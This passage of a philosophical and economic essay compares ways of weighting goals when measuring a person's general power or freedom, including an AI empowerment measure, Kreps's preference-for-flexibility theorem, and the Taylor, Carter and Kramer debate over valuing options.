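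Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is never lower than empowerment in a simple case, where a perfectly rational person makes one choice, the goals are single outcomes and the probabilities are not squared. Even then, the two measures can rank positions in opposite orders. Applying the usual squared version to Ines's offices, with the postings as the only outcomes, shows how much the result also depends on the list of goals.

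| Measure | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham, four goals (each single office) | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham, 15 goals (every non-empty set of offices) | 3.02 bits | 2.90 bits |

Both lists give every goal a weight of one and treat the offices alike. The longer list includes goals such as "any office but the third", which the veto guarantees. There are enough of these goals to reverse the order.

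The measure does improve on counting in one respect, because it allows for mistakes. In the counting theorem an extra option always adds freedom, but by this measure it doesn't always add power for someone who sometimes picks the wrong option. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer such a person. It stops at about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks what she wants and ζ is the exponent, normally 2. With β = 2, the robot offers six options, and she gets the one she wants about 60% of the time.

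The robot also needs to predict what everyone else will do in order to estimate what one person can achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* uses equal weights here too, drawing other people's goals uniformly from their lists. Fairness can't justify these weights, because they are meant to predict what people will do. For example, a robot that assumes each pedestrian is equally likely to want any destination will often mispredict where the crowd is going.

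The same paper reports a small simulation. A person in a grid of cells is stuck behind a locked door, and the robot, which doesn't know where she wants to go, treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging for the learning method, but it doesn't test how the goals are weighted. Unlocking the door adds destinations and removes none, so any weighting that gives some weight to the cells beyond it would favour the same behaviour. A harder test would let the robot open only one of two doors, with ten empty storerooms behind one and a kitchen and a bathroom behind the other. If each room counts equally as a goal, the robot would probably open the door to the storerooms.

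Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the measure if it divides some goals into many more variants than others, or if some goals are much broader than others. They consider making every state of the model a goal, which removes the choice of list but makes the weights depend on how finely the model divides the world. They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over goals, weighted by probabilities that the robot updates as it learns what people want. With no updating, the robot simply empowers people, and with fast updating it becomes an ordinary assistant. For example, a robot that had learned that the person at the two doors was hungry would open the door to the kitchen.

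## Weighting goals by one's own uncertain future tastes

A robot that learns what people want weights their possible goals by its own uncertainty about them. People are often just as unsure what they themselves will want, and some economists use that uncertainty to set the weights. On this account, the weights are the chooser's own, and she reveals them by the options she keeps open.

Tjalling Koopmans raised the subject in 1964 in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, where he treated planning as a series of choices, each fixing the options left for the next. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked why someone might prefer a larger menu when she will end up with only one item from it.

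Suppose Ines is booking a table for a dinner several months away, and she prefers a restaurant that serves both steak and salad to one that serves only steak and to one that serves only salad. If she already knew what she would want, she would have no reason for this preference. She could value each menu at its best item, so a menu with both would be worth exactly as much to her as the better of the two alone. Kreps explains her preference by saying that she acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

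### Two axioms and a sum

Kreps assumes that Ines can rank all the menus she could make from a finite list of sure outcomes, with no gaps and no circles. Write *A* ≿ *B* when menu *A* is at least as good for her as menu *B*, *A* ~ *B* when they are equally good, and *A* ∪ *B* for the menu that combines them. Her ranking has to satisfy two axioms:

- *Flexibility*: if *A* contains everything on *B*, then *A* ≿ *B*.
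- *Submodularity*: if *A* ~ *A* ∪ *B*, then *A* ∪ *C* ~ *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C* for every menu *C*.

Flexibility means that extra options never hurt. Submodularity means that an option that adds nothing to a small menu also adds nothing to a larger menu that contains it. If Ines sees no point in adding fish to a menu of steak and salad, she will see none when the menu also has soup. This is reasonable for someone who will eat only one dish, because fish is worth adding only if she might prefer it to everything else on offer, and a longer menu makes that less likely.

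Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a finite set *S* of possible future tastes, and a score *U*(*b*, *s*) for each outcome *b* under each taste *s*, such that she prefers the menus with the higher values of

*V*(*A*) = Σ max *U*(*b*, *s*)

The sum runs over the tastes in *S*, and the maximum over the options *b* on menu *A*. Each taste is a way of scoring outcomes, so it is a goal. The formula is therefore the obvious measure of general power from earlier, the weighted sum of best scores, with each goal's weight already multiplied into its scores.

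Suppose that on the evening Ines will be either hungry or not, with equal weights, and that her scores are as follows.

| Mood | Weight | Steak | Fish | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

She would pick fish from a menu of fish and salad if she were hungry and salad if she weren't, so the menu is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A menu with only steak is worth 2, so she prefers it to the menu of fish and salad. A menu of steak and salad is worth 2.5, more than either dish alone. Adding fish to that menu doesn't change its value, because she wouldn't order fish whether or not she was hungry.

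### From a ranking back to weights

The half of the theorem that matters for general power goes from a ranking to weights. Suppose someone ranks every pair of menus and claims to have used no weighting over goals. If her ranking satisfies the two axioms, some list of weighted goals would have produced exactly the same ranking, so she ranks menus as if she had used a weighting.

One can build such weights directly. Each menu *M* is assigned a craving for any dish that would improve it, and for no others. Every menu ranked above *M* must contain one of these dishes, because submodularity implies that if each dish in a set adds nothing to *M*, the whole set adds nothing. One then works down from the best menus, giving each craving enough weight to keep the menus that don't satisfy it in their proper place in the ranking.

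Four cravings are enough to represent Ines's ranking: steak (weight 3), either steak or fish (weight 2), either fish or salad (weight 1), and salad (weight 1). A menu's value is the total weight of the cravings it can satisfy.

| Menu | Value with two moods | Value with four cravings |
|---|---|---|
| Steak, fish, salad | 2.5 | 7 |
| Steak, salad | 2.5 | 7 |
| Steak, fish | 2.3 | 6 |
| Steak | 2.0 | 5 |
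| Fish, salad | 1.5 | 4 |
| Fish | 1.3 | 3 |
| Salad | 0.5 | 2 |

Both columns give the same order, although neither mood is among the cravings. So Ines's ranking implies that she acts as if she had some weighting over goals, but it doesn't determine the weights or even which goals are weighted.

Her ranking of menus doesn't determine that she adds anything up, either. Kreps found that replacing the sum with any other strictly increasing way of combining the tastes allows no new rankings. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon (2018) dropped submodularity and showed that any numerical measure that respects flexibility equals the value of the menu to an extreme pessimist. She scores the best option on the menu under each possible taste, and values the menu at the lowest of these scores.

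Suppose such a pessimist has a menu with only soup. Adding just steak gains her nothing, because she might not be hungry, and adding just salad gains her nothing, because she might be hungry. Adding both leaves her better off whether or not she is hungry. Steak is therefore worthless when added to soup but valuable when added to soup and salad, which submodularity rules out.

This offers a partial way out for someone who wants a complete ranking without weights. The pessimist needs no view about how likely or important each goal is. But she still needs a list of goals, since adding one can lower the minimum, and scores she can compare between goals, since otherwise "lowest" has no meaning. Gorno and Natenzon's result covers every ranking that respects flexibility, including Ines's. So the same choices between menus fit both a person who averages over two moods and a person who fears the worst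 of several. Kreps's theorem shows that nobody could tell a ranking of this kind from a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that a weighting produced the ranking.

### Recovering the tastes with lotteries

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed much of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries. They illustrate the problem with someone who always prefers the longer of two menus, a ranking that meets both of Kreps's axioms. With three outcomes, this ranking fits two sets of tastes equally well. In one set, each taste has a single favourite and is indifferent between the other two outcomes. In the other, no taste has ties, so the two sets have no taste in common.

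Ordering by length also doesn't determine whether the veto or the boost ranks higher, because it is compatible with almost any mixture of easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents. With three offices, the veto has a higher average than the boost only if the easy-to-please goals have more than a third of the weight.

Menus of lotteries can settle this. Dekel and colleagues assume that each future taste ranks lotteries by their expected score. With three dishes, one can draw a round menu in the middle of the triangle of lotteries, consisting of all those close to an equal chance of each dish. Each taste has exactly one favourite on this menu, somewhere on the rim, and different tastes have different favourites. Now shave a thin sliver off the rim. Ines will mind only if one of her possible tastes has its favourite there. If she has the two moods, this happens at two places on the rim, and if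 she has the four cravings, it happens at four. (The proof by Dekel and colleagues uses many-sided menus and removes one side at a time.)

They prove that if a finite set of tastes of this kind fits the ranking, no other such set does. If the ranking also satisfies *independence*, meaning that mixing two menus in the same proportion with a third never changes their order, then adding up across tastes is meaningful, because any other way of combining the same tastes only rescales the sum. Without the assumption about expected scores, other sets of tastes can also fit. But if the person values flexibility and their ranking satisfies a weak form of independence, the set of expected-score tastes is the smallest that fits.

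The result also applies to measures of power that start from a list of goals. For a fully rational person and no discounting, Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks menus of lotteries in a way that Dekel and colleagues cover. The full ranking therefore determines the list of goals, apart from the trivial goal that every outcome satisfies. This explains why changing the list from single offices to all sets of offices was able to reverse the order of the veto and the boost.

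### Likely or intense?

Even choices among menus of lotteries don't separate how likely each mood is from how much Ines cares about her meal in that mood. In the first example, the two moods had equal weights, steak scored 4 when she was hungry, and salad scored 1 when she wasn't. In another version, she is much more likely to be hungry, but she cares as much about salad when she isn't hungry as about steak when she is.

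| Mood | Weight | Steak | Fish | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Not hungry | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

For steak, the weight times the top score is 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the first version and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 in the second. For salad, it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 in the second. The products for fish match too. Every menu, including every menu of lotteries, therefore has the same value in both versions, because the second version multiplies the expected score under each taste by a constant and divides that taste's weight by the same constant.

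Replacing each taste's weight with any other positive weight leaves the ranking of menus unchanged, provided the taste's scores are multiplied by the old weight and divided by the new one. A taste can be important in the ranking because it is likely to occur or because a lot depends on it when it does, and choices between menus depend only on the product of its weight and its scores.

To predict how many steaks it will need, a restaurant has to know whether Ines will be hungry with probability 0.5 or 0.8. Her choice of restaurant doesn't reveal this, even if she chooses according to a complete and consistent ranking.

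We can normally learn how likely a person thinks rain is from the bets she will take on it, because ten pounds is worth about the same to her whether it rains or not. Dekel and colleagues explain that this method fails when she is uncertain about her own tastes, because the value of the prize then changes with the event she is betting on. They suggest using something whose value stays fixed across tastes, such as money. If Ines would pay the same extra amount for steak when hungry as for salad when not, and a pound matters equally to her in both moods, then the second table is the right one.

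### Evidence from later choices

Another remedy is to observe what Ines orders. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines a person's ranking of menus with how often she later chooses each item from them. Suppose that Ines orders steak on 80% of her visits to places that serve steak and salad. This fixes the weights at 0.8 and 0.2, and her earlier ranking of menus then fixes the scores, up to a common scale. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because her orders show how often each taste occurs but not how much it matters, while her ranking determines only the product of each taste's weight and score.

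Two conditions link the stages. If the person strictly prefers in advance to have an option added to a menu, she must sometimes choose that option later. Conversely, if she sometimes chooses an added option, and not merely to break a tie, she must have preferred in advance to have it added. Ahn and Sarver prove that when both conditions hold, the same tastes, probabilities and scores account for both stages.

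The conditions fail if Ines sometimes orders fish although she never cared in advance whether a restaurant served it, which suggests that she didn't foresee this taste. They also fail if she always insists on a restaurant with salad but never orders any. Ahn and Sarver interpret this second pattern as a sign of a "pure preference for freedom of choice". In that case, the weights in her ranking of menus are not forecasts of her tastes, and it would be a mistake to predict her orders from them.

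The method needs many similar choices by a person whose expectations stay the same. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that someone who discovers an unforeseen taste should learn from it, which changes her ranking of menus during data collection. For large and rare decisions, such as moving to another country, there are no choice frequencies to use.

### Evidence from public events

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, identifies the probabilities without observing any later choice. He lets menus depend on a public event related to the person's tastes. In his example, a retailer signs a contract with her supplier today and will learn tomorrow whether demand is high or low. Only she will know the demand, but everyone will see whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can offer her different options depending on confidence.

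Suppose that high and low confidence are equally likely, and that the retailer wants a large delivery if demand is high and a small one if it is low. A contract gives her one option with a 50% chance of the large delivery and another that makes the small one more likely. She uses the first option only when demand is high. If she would be equally happy to raise that option's chance of a large delivery by 5 percentage points when confidence is high or by 10 points when it is low, she must think high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low.

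Suppose also that improving her chance of a small delivery is worth three times as much to her when confidence is low as when it is high. Let *p* be the probability of high demand when confidence is low. The probability is then 2*p* when confidence is high, so low demand has probability 1 − *p* when confidence is low and 1 − 2*p* when it is high. The second comparison gives 1 − *p* = 3(1 − 2*p*), so *p* = 0.4. She therefore expects high demand with probability 0.4 if confidence is low and 0.8 if it is high.

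The calculation needs public events that shift her expectations in enough different ways. If confidence were uninformative about demand, both ratios would be 1 and any *p* would fit. Sadowski proves that the probabilities are unique exactly when there are as many independent patterns of expectations as there are possible tastes. He also states the condition in terms of choices, requiring that whenever having two menus together is better than having one of them, there is some public event in which the person is not indifferent between the two.

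A substantial assumption remains, that confidence affects how likely high demand is but not how much a large delivery is worth when demand is high. Without it, the retailer's choices also fit an explanation in which demand is always equally likely to be high or low, but a large delivery is worth twice as much when confidence is high and a small one three times as much when confidence is low. Sadowski shows that his assumption places no extra restriction on the ranking of contracts, so no choice between contracts could refute it. He warns that the true intensities might vary with the public event, which would matter when using the probabilities to forecast behaviour.

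Some economists avoid the problem by making the person uncertain about facts instead of her future tastes. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2013) studies someone who expects to learn facts before she chooses. Her options are bets whose results depend on those facts, and her ranking of menus of these bets determines a unique probability for each belief she may come to hold. Here a given result can keep the same score whatever she learns.

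We can work out the weights a person gives to her possible future goals only if we have more than her ranking of menus, such as a record of her later choices or an assumption that some score stays constant. When we can, the resulting distribution has a better claim to be privileged than an even spread over goals, at least when the decision is hers, because it is her own view of what she will want.

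### Flexibility as a measure of freedom

In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed using this model to measure freedom. A person's freedom would be the expected score of the best option on her menu, given her uncertainty about what her preferences will be. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), a commentary on Amartya Sen's work, he points out difficulties in other formal accounts of freedom and "mildly" supports his own earlier one.

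Foster discusses Arrow's proposal together with effective freedom. Arrow's measure can compare menus that effective freedom can't. For example, Kamala ranks films *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* in that order when she wants dancing and in reverse when she wants fights. Effective freedom can't compare a menu of *w* and *y* with a menu of *x* and *z*, because each is better in one of her moods. If her films score 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst in each mood, Arrow's measure ranks the menu of *w* and *y* higher whenever she is more likely to want dancing. The extra comparisons depend on those probabilities and on the assumption that she cares equally about the choice of film in both moods.

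Suppes, in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, objects that valuing a set of options by the best expected utility it offers amounts to "eliminating the concept of freedom" in favour of maximising utility, and he considers Kreps's theory close to this. His evidence is that such a ranking violates the axiom that adding the same option to two menus preserves their order. Ines's dinner is an example. She values fish alone at 1.3 and salad alone at 0.5, but adding steak to both menus reverses their order, with steak and salad at 2.5 and steak and fish at 2.3.

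This result seems to be a merit. Fish is a compromise that suits Ines moderately well in either mood. If steak is already available for when she is hungry, adding salad for when she isn't serves her better than adding fish. An option's value for achieving unknown goals depends on which other options are available, and a measure should reflect that.

A more serious difficulty is that liking flexibility for oneself is different from having power. Suppose Omar is certain that he will want salad. By his own weighting, a restaurant that serves only salad is as good as one that serves everything, so the measure assigns him equal freedom in both. Ines, who is unsure what she will want, has more freedom in the second by the same measure. Yet both could order the same things. The measure reflects a difference in how certain they are about their tastes. Dekel and colleagues use the size of a person's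 set of tastes as an indicator of her uncertainty about the future.

A change in what someone knows about herself can also change the measure. *Preference for Flexibility and Dynamic Consistency* gives the example of Jane, who is choosing a bar for the evening and may turn out to be the designated driver. She cares whether the bar has orange juice only if she is driving. At lunch she learns that someone else will drive, and bars with orange juice lose their advantage. It is sensible for her to revise her plans, but the menus haven't changed and she can still order the juice.

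Some people even prefer less choice. Someone trying to give up crisps may want none in the cupboard. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by dropping the flexibility axiom, so that some tastes can count negatively when a person evaluates a menu in advance. Her ranking of menus then reflects which temptations she wants to face. Having crisps in the house still adds to what she could bring about, which is why she wants them gone.

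A defender of Arrow's approach can reply that it was meant to measure the value of options to the person who has them. Such a measure should depend on her expectations, and it works well for someone deciding which restaurant to book or which job will keep the right options available. But it is of little use for comparing people. Ines's scores and Omar's have no common unit, so a higher total for her would not show that she has more freedom than he does.

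One could instead average over all the tastes Omar could have, including those he is sure he will never have. A salad-only menu would then score lower than a full one, as it should if the aim is to describe his power. But his own choices can't supply the weights for this average, because he gives those other tastes no weight. The weights would have to come from someone else's uncertainty about his goals, or from a judgement about which tastes matter.

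## Weighting outcomes by their importance

Philosophers have long argued about which options matter most, usually while discussing freedom, and their question is close to the one about power. Many take a person's freedom to be the range of things she is able to do. Others count only the obstacles that people create, so a snowdrift against her door leaves her unable to go out but not unfree. On either view, saying that one person is freer *overall* than another requires deciding how to add up very different freedoms.

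### Traffic lights and a ban on religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) that freedom can't be measured by counting unobstructed acts. He compared London with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion in 1967. Albania probably had far fewer traffic lights per head. Traffic lights hold up nearly everyone in London every day, whereas only a minority of people practise religion in public, and most of those do so once a week. So London's lights probably restrict more acts than Albania's ban does, and on a simple count Albania would have a good claim to be the freer country.

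Suppose that 100 Londoners each have to stop at red lights 20 times a week, and 100 Albanians each have to stop 5 times. Albania's ban on worship also keeps 30 of the Albanians from a weekly service. If every restriction counts equally, London has 2,000 a week and Albania has 530. Albania comes out as more restricted only if one missed service counts for more than 50 stops at a red light.

Taylor thinks we already apply a weight of this kind without noticing it. He defines freedom as the absence of obstacles to *significant* action, and an action is significant because of its place in human purposes. In terms of goals, he replaces equal weights on single-outcome goals with unequal ones. He also says that fears and spiteful impulses can be obstacles. He thinks a person can be wrong about which of her own purposes matter most, which affects who is entitled to set the weights.

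The example is a good argument against counting separate acts equally. It is weaker evidence that the weights must express values, because Albania's government restricted much more than worship. A complete count of what people there could not do might rank London ahead without any weights.

### Power over issues

Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, analyses power one issue at a time. An issue is a question with several possible answers, only one of which can come about, such as whether a town builds a bypass. A resident has power over this issue if she would get the bypass if she wanted it, and would get no bypass if she wanted none. Getting what she wants isn't enough. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has no power over the weather, because it would have rained anyway. The political theorist Brian Barry similarly distinguished power from luck. The article *power and luck*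 quotes his definition of power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been "in the direction he desires".

Goldman also holds that a person has less power over an outcome when securing it would cost them more. An official who can stop the bypass with a signature has more power over it than a resident who could stop it only by spending her savings on lawyers.

This determines who has power over the bypass, but not how to compare the power of someone who chooses the colour of the town's benches with that of someone who chooses where the hospital goes, since each controls one issue. A weight that suits Goldman's approach is the difference that an issue makes to the welfare of everyone it affects. The hospital then counts for far more than the benches, even if the person who controls the benches cares about nothing else, because that person's wishes have no special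 standing.

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss treats power as the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not this involves getting others to act. He distinguishes a person's general ability from her *ableness*, which is what she can do as things stand. A good swimmer keeps her ability to swim when the pool is locked, but she lacks the ableness. The positions compared so far determine an agent's ableness.

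Comparing two people's overall power is easy when one can bring about everything the other can and more. Otherwise, someone has to judge which outcomes are more significant. Morriss distinguishes practical, moral and evaluative settings in which people talk about power, and each suggests different judges.

| Setting | Example of the question | Whose valuation suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Who could get this tax law changed? | The person asking, who has her own aims |
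| Moral | Who could have prevented the flood? | Anyone assessing the harm to the victims |
| Evaluative | How well does this society enable its members to live? | The members, or a theory of what they need |

On this approach, a person's overall power may exist only relative to a reason for asking about it. A newspaper owner may be very powerful to a politician who needs good coverage and unimportant to an engineer who needs a dam repaired. This is a reasonable account of how people use the word "power", but it provides no single ranking. Two people with different reasons for asking can rank the same person differently and both be right.

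### Measuring freedom without valuing the options

Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter think that importance has no place in the measurement of freedom. In 1983 Steiner proposed dividing the number of actions that a person is free to do by the number she is free to do plus the number she is unfree to do. Someone who is free to do 80 actions and unfree to do 20 scores 0.8, whatever the actions are. (Both he and Carter count actions in physical units of space and time.)

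Steiner excludes desires and values from judgements about single actions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains his view with the threat "Your money or your life!" The threat makes keeping one's money much less attractive, but not impossible. Counting the threat itself as a loss of freedom would require mentioning what the victim wants, so Steiner doesn't count it. The victim becomes unfree only if the robber carries it out. Steiner's view therefore differs from Goldman's, whose allowance for cost depends on what the agent would mind losing.

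This seems to imply that most laws leave people as free as before, since a law usually punishes an act without physically preventing it. Carter avoids this implication by counting combinations of acts. Suppose that every Sunday a woman can attend a service or not, and on each of the next six days she can go out or stay in. She has 2 × 64 = 128 possible weeks. If the penalty for attending is six days in a cell, she can still attend, but only one of the 64 weeks that begin with a service remains possible. The 64 weeks that begin without a service are unaffected, so she has 65 left. The law has removed nearly half of her possible weeks, although she remains free to do each act on its own.

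Counting combinations therefore partly answers Taylor, because it can distinguish traffic laws from religious persecution without giving religion extra weight. A driver who runs a red light usually gets a fine, which rules out a few purchases, while a government that imprisons worshippers rules out a large share of what they could have done.

But the difference comes from the penalty. If the law punished wearing a green hat on Sunday with six days in a cell, the same woman would again have 65 weeks left out of 128. Taylor would presumably say she loses more when the law forbids her religion. Carter can accept that the ban on worship is the worse law, because it takes away something more valuable, and still deny that it takes away more freedom.

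He keeps them apart because he thinks freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning that having options is valuable beyond the value of any particular thing one might do with them. Consider a government that works out the ten activities that would be best for each citizen, guarantees those ten, and forbids everything else. If each option counts only for its own importance, the citizens have lost almost nothing. Anyone who thinks they have lost something substantial must also count options that are worth little individually.

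Carter adds two objections to weights in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*. He writes that value-laden judgements of overall freedom lead to "grave problems of interpersonal comparability". He also says that most recent accounts are inconsistent, because they treat whether someone is free to leave the country as a matter of fact but let other goods affect how free she is overall.

The charge of inconsistency isn't convincing. Whether a painting hangs in a museum is a matter of fact, while how good the museum's collection is depends on judgements about paintings, and there is no contradiction in this. Carter could reply that he is asking about size, not quality. That would be fair if people who call one country freer than another are talking only about size, which Taylor disputes.

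The argument from non-specific value is harder to answer, but it supports less than Carter needs. Money is the usual example of something valuable whatever one wants to use it for. But a wage's purchasing power depends on prices, and a price index weights each good by how much people spend on it. A rise in the price of bread reduces the value of money more than an equal rise in the price of saffron. So even if a good serves unspecified purposes, it doesn't follow that we should measure it without regard to what it gives access to.

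A physical count has the same weakness as a measure of power that a plain count of options has. It implicitly weights goals in proportion to the space and time they take up, and few people would choose that weighting if they were thinking about goals.

### Multiplying size by importance

Matthew Kramer takes a position between Taylor's and Carter's in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). According to the Cambridge Forum for Legal and Political Philosophy's *Professor Matthew Kramer*, he holds that whether a particular freedom exists is a matter of fact, which we can confirm without making value judgments. A person's overall freedom, however, depends partly on how important her freedoms are. Kramer gives each freedom an *evaluative multiplier*, a factor that increases its contribution to the total according to its importance.

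Suppose that going to a service and going to a car park each count for one unit of physical extent, and that the multipliers are 60 and 1. Someone who can do both has 61 units of freedom. Losing access to the car park reduces her freedom by 1, so the loss still counts, as Carter would want, and losing access to the service reduces it by 60, as Taylor would want. The guardian government that leaves its citizens only the ten best activities does take away freedom on this measure, because each of the thousands of minor options it forbids had a small positive value.

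The compromise doesn't settle how large the multipliers should be. With the invented figures for London and Albania, Albania is less free than London if the multiplier for worship is 60, but freer if it is 40. So which place is freer still depends on the weights, as it did on Taylor's account.

Critics also object that a mixed measure no longer captures what is valuable about freedom as such. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, answers that the importance of particular freedoms can be a constituent of the amount of freedom without being what is measured. He compares this to measuring the water in a glass, which in a sense measures hydrogen and oxygen, but only as constituents of water. Even the choice of an ordinary unit can depend on what people care about. We usually measure food in calories and not by how well it satisfies hunger, and he suggests that this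 is probably because people in rich countries worry more about obesity than about going hungry.

This answers the objection that a partly evaluative measure is confused, but not the objection that people who care about different things will need different units. A cook on a lifeboat and a dietician can use the same calorie table for different purposes, but there is no equivalent table for freedom until someone decides how much weight each outcome gets.

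Variety is a difficulty for Carter's view, as it was for equal counting. Most people think that someone who can already take a blue bus gains more freedom from being able to take a train than from being able to take a red bus. Carter tries to explain this in physical terms. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* argues that he can't, because options are diverse only if they differ *significantly*, and significance depends on values. Defenders of value-free measurement who want variety to count may therefore have to accept some valuation.

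Some economists combine size and value in other ways. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) uses the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by the sets of lives they could lead. Its method balances freedom of choice against the value a person places on her options, and allows for her preferences about how diverse those options should be. This makes explicit the question of whose valuation counts, which Kramer's multipliers leave open.

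### Weights from the agent's desires

The obvious way to weight outcomes is by how much the person herself cares about them. If Ines cares about music and not sport, her access to concerts seems to matter more for her power than her access to a football pitch. The difficulty is that this weighting would count a prisoner as more powerful once he came to want only what he can have.

Suppose three issues matter: whether one can leave the building, whom one spends the evening with, and what one reads. A contented prisoner controls only what he reads, and that is all he cares about. Ines controls what she reads and can leave the building, but her job determines whom she spends the evening with. She cares about the three issues equally.

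| Issue | Prisoner controls it | His weight | Ines controls it | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | No | 0 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Company | No | 0 | No | 1/3 |
| Reading | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Total controlled | | 1 | | 2/3 |

He ranks above her, although she controls everything he controls and one thing more. This happens only because each person has a separate set of weights, since no single set can reverse a case of dominance like this one.

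He could also gain power by giving up wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin on a man with a wounded leg, who can free himself from pain either by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. Advocates of negative liberty avoid such conclusions by defining freedom as being unprevented from doing whatever one *might* desire to do.

Goldman's test makes the same correction for single issues. The prisoner has no power over leaving, because he would stay locked in even if he wanted to go. But the test doesn't change the weights. If leaving counts for nothing because he doesn't care about it, his total is still perfect. One would have to weight leaving by how much he might care about it, and, as with Omar and his salad, his own choices can't supply that weight.

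One could instead exclude desires that arose in the wrong way. The philosopher John Christman ties positive liberty to how a person formed her desires, asking whether she knew of reasonable alternatives that were open to her and weighed them rationally. This test excludes the desires of the prisoner who resigned himself to his cell, but not those of a monk who chose his monastery after careful thought and whose abbot later locked the gate for good. The monk controls everything he cares about, but he has lost power over where he goes.

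Whether this is a defect depends on what the ranking is used for. The monk's own weights are useful for predicting whether he will pay for a key, and they imply that he won't. But they don't describe what he could bring about, and they are a bad guide for anyone deciding who needs help.

### Weights from the observer

If an observer applies one set of weights to everybody, the prisoner can't rank above Ines. The most readily available weights are the observer's own values, but these differ between observers. With the figures for London and Albania, someone who thinks a service is worth 100 crossings will call London freer, and someone who thinks it is worth 20 will call Albania freer, even though they agree on every restriction in both places. One could fairly object that they mean different quantities by "freer".

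People who weight outcomes differently can still work out what each other would conclude, and a report that states its weights lets readers substitute their own. For many practical purposes, this is enough. A charity that thinks schooling matters more than anything else can publish its weights and rank villages by them. But it can't expect a charity with other priorities to accept the ranking as a measure of how much power the villagers have.

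Outcomes could also be weighted by values that a whole society shares. Berlin's list of what determines the extent of a person's freedom includes both how important the possibilities are in her plan of life and how much general sentiment in her society values them. But general sentiment can be hostile. Suppose that one resident in a hundred belongs to a sect and values its weekly service as highly as 5,000 crossings, while the other 99 give it no value. The average is 50. Since a ban on the services affects only one resident in a hundred, it then counts for no more than making every resident stop at a red light once more each fortnight. Shared values therefore give the least protection to the people who most need a measure of freedom to count their losses.

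### Weights from what really matters

Taylor himself seems to think that some purposes are more important than others whether or not a particular person or society recognises this. If he is right, the prisoner can't change the weights by giving up his wants, and the hostile majority can't change them by disliking the sect. It would also follow that when observers disagree about the weights, at least one of them is mistaken.

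Weighting outcomes by their importance requires a theory of value, and people disagree deeply about what is valuable. A measure that presupposes such a theory can't serve as common ground between a government that thinks religion is an illusion and citizens who think it is the point of life. Taylor's further claim that people can be wrong about their own purposes invites a worry that Berlin raised: once rulers claim to know a person's real purposes better than she does, they can coerce her in the name of her own freedom. Objective weights don't logically imply such coercion, since one can believe that religion is important and also that nobody should be forced to practise it. But Berlin's worry is a reason to be careful about who announces the weights.

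Importance must also be distinguished from goodness. John Locke wrote that a fence hardly deserves to be called confinement if it "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices". If bad options carry no weight, removing them doesn't reduce freedom, and if they carry negative weight, removing them increases it. Even if this is a good account of liberty, it is a poor account of power. A general who can destroy a city has a great deal of power because the outcome would be terrible. For power, the weight on an issue should depend on how much is at stake, whether good or bad, as it does when issues are weighted by the difference they make to people's welfare. Measuring that difference still requires a theory of welfare.

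Once such a theory supplies the weights, it isn't clear what the idea of overall freedom adds. Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls hold that freedom is not valuable as such. On their view, claims about equal or maximal liberty are shorthand for the claim that people should have the specific liberties on some adequate list, chosen for the sake of other values. Rawls's primary goods are a list with a similar purpose. The analogous position about power is to stop ranking people by general power and ask which valuable things each of them can secure. Carter would reply that this leaves out the non-specific value of having options, and the example of citizens whose government guarantees them only the ten best activities gives this reply some force.

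Objective weights can be useful even if nobody knows them exactly. In the invented figures, Albania ranks below London whenever a service counts for more than 50 crossings. Someone who says 60 and someone who says 10,000 can therefore agree about which is freer, because both put the weight above 50. This gives only a partial ranking, since a pair stays unranked when its order changes within the range of defensible weights.

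Berlin seems to have had something like this in mind. He thought a person's freedoms could never be summed precisely or beyond dispute, but he still found valid reasons for saying that the average Swede of 1958 was "a good deal freer" than the average citizen of Spain or Albania (quoted in the European Liberal Forum's *Liberal Read 19 Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin*, 2023). That comparison is safe because Swedes were better off on many freedoms that almost everyone counts as important, and only extreme weights on the exceptions would reverse it. Less extreme weights could reverse a comparison between Sweden and Norway, so anyone making it would have to defend their weights.

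## Goods said to be useful whatever one wants

People who disagree about how much religion or music matters might still agree that money and legal rights help with both. If some means serve almost any aim, one could compare people's positions by how much of those means they have, without weighting the aims. The American philosopher John Rawls made the most developed attempt at this, because he wanted to compare citizens' prospects without judging how they choose to live.

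### The claim of 1971

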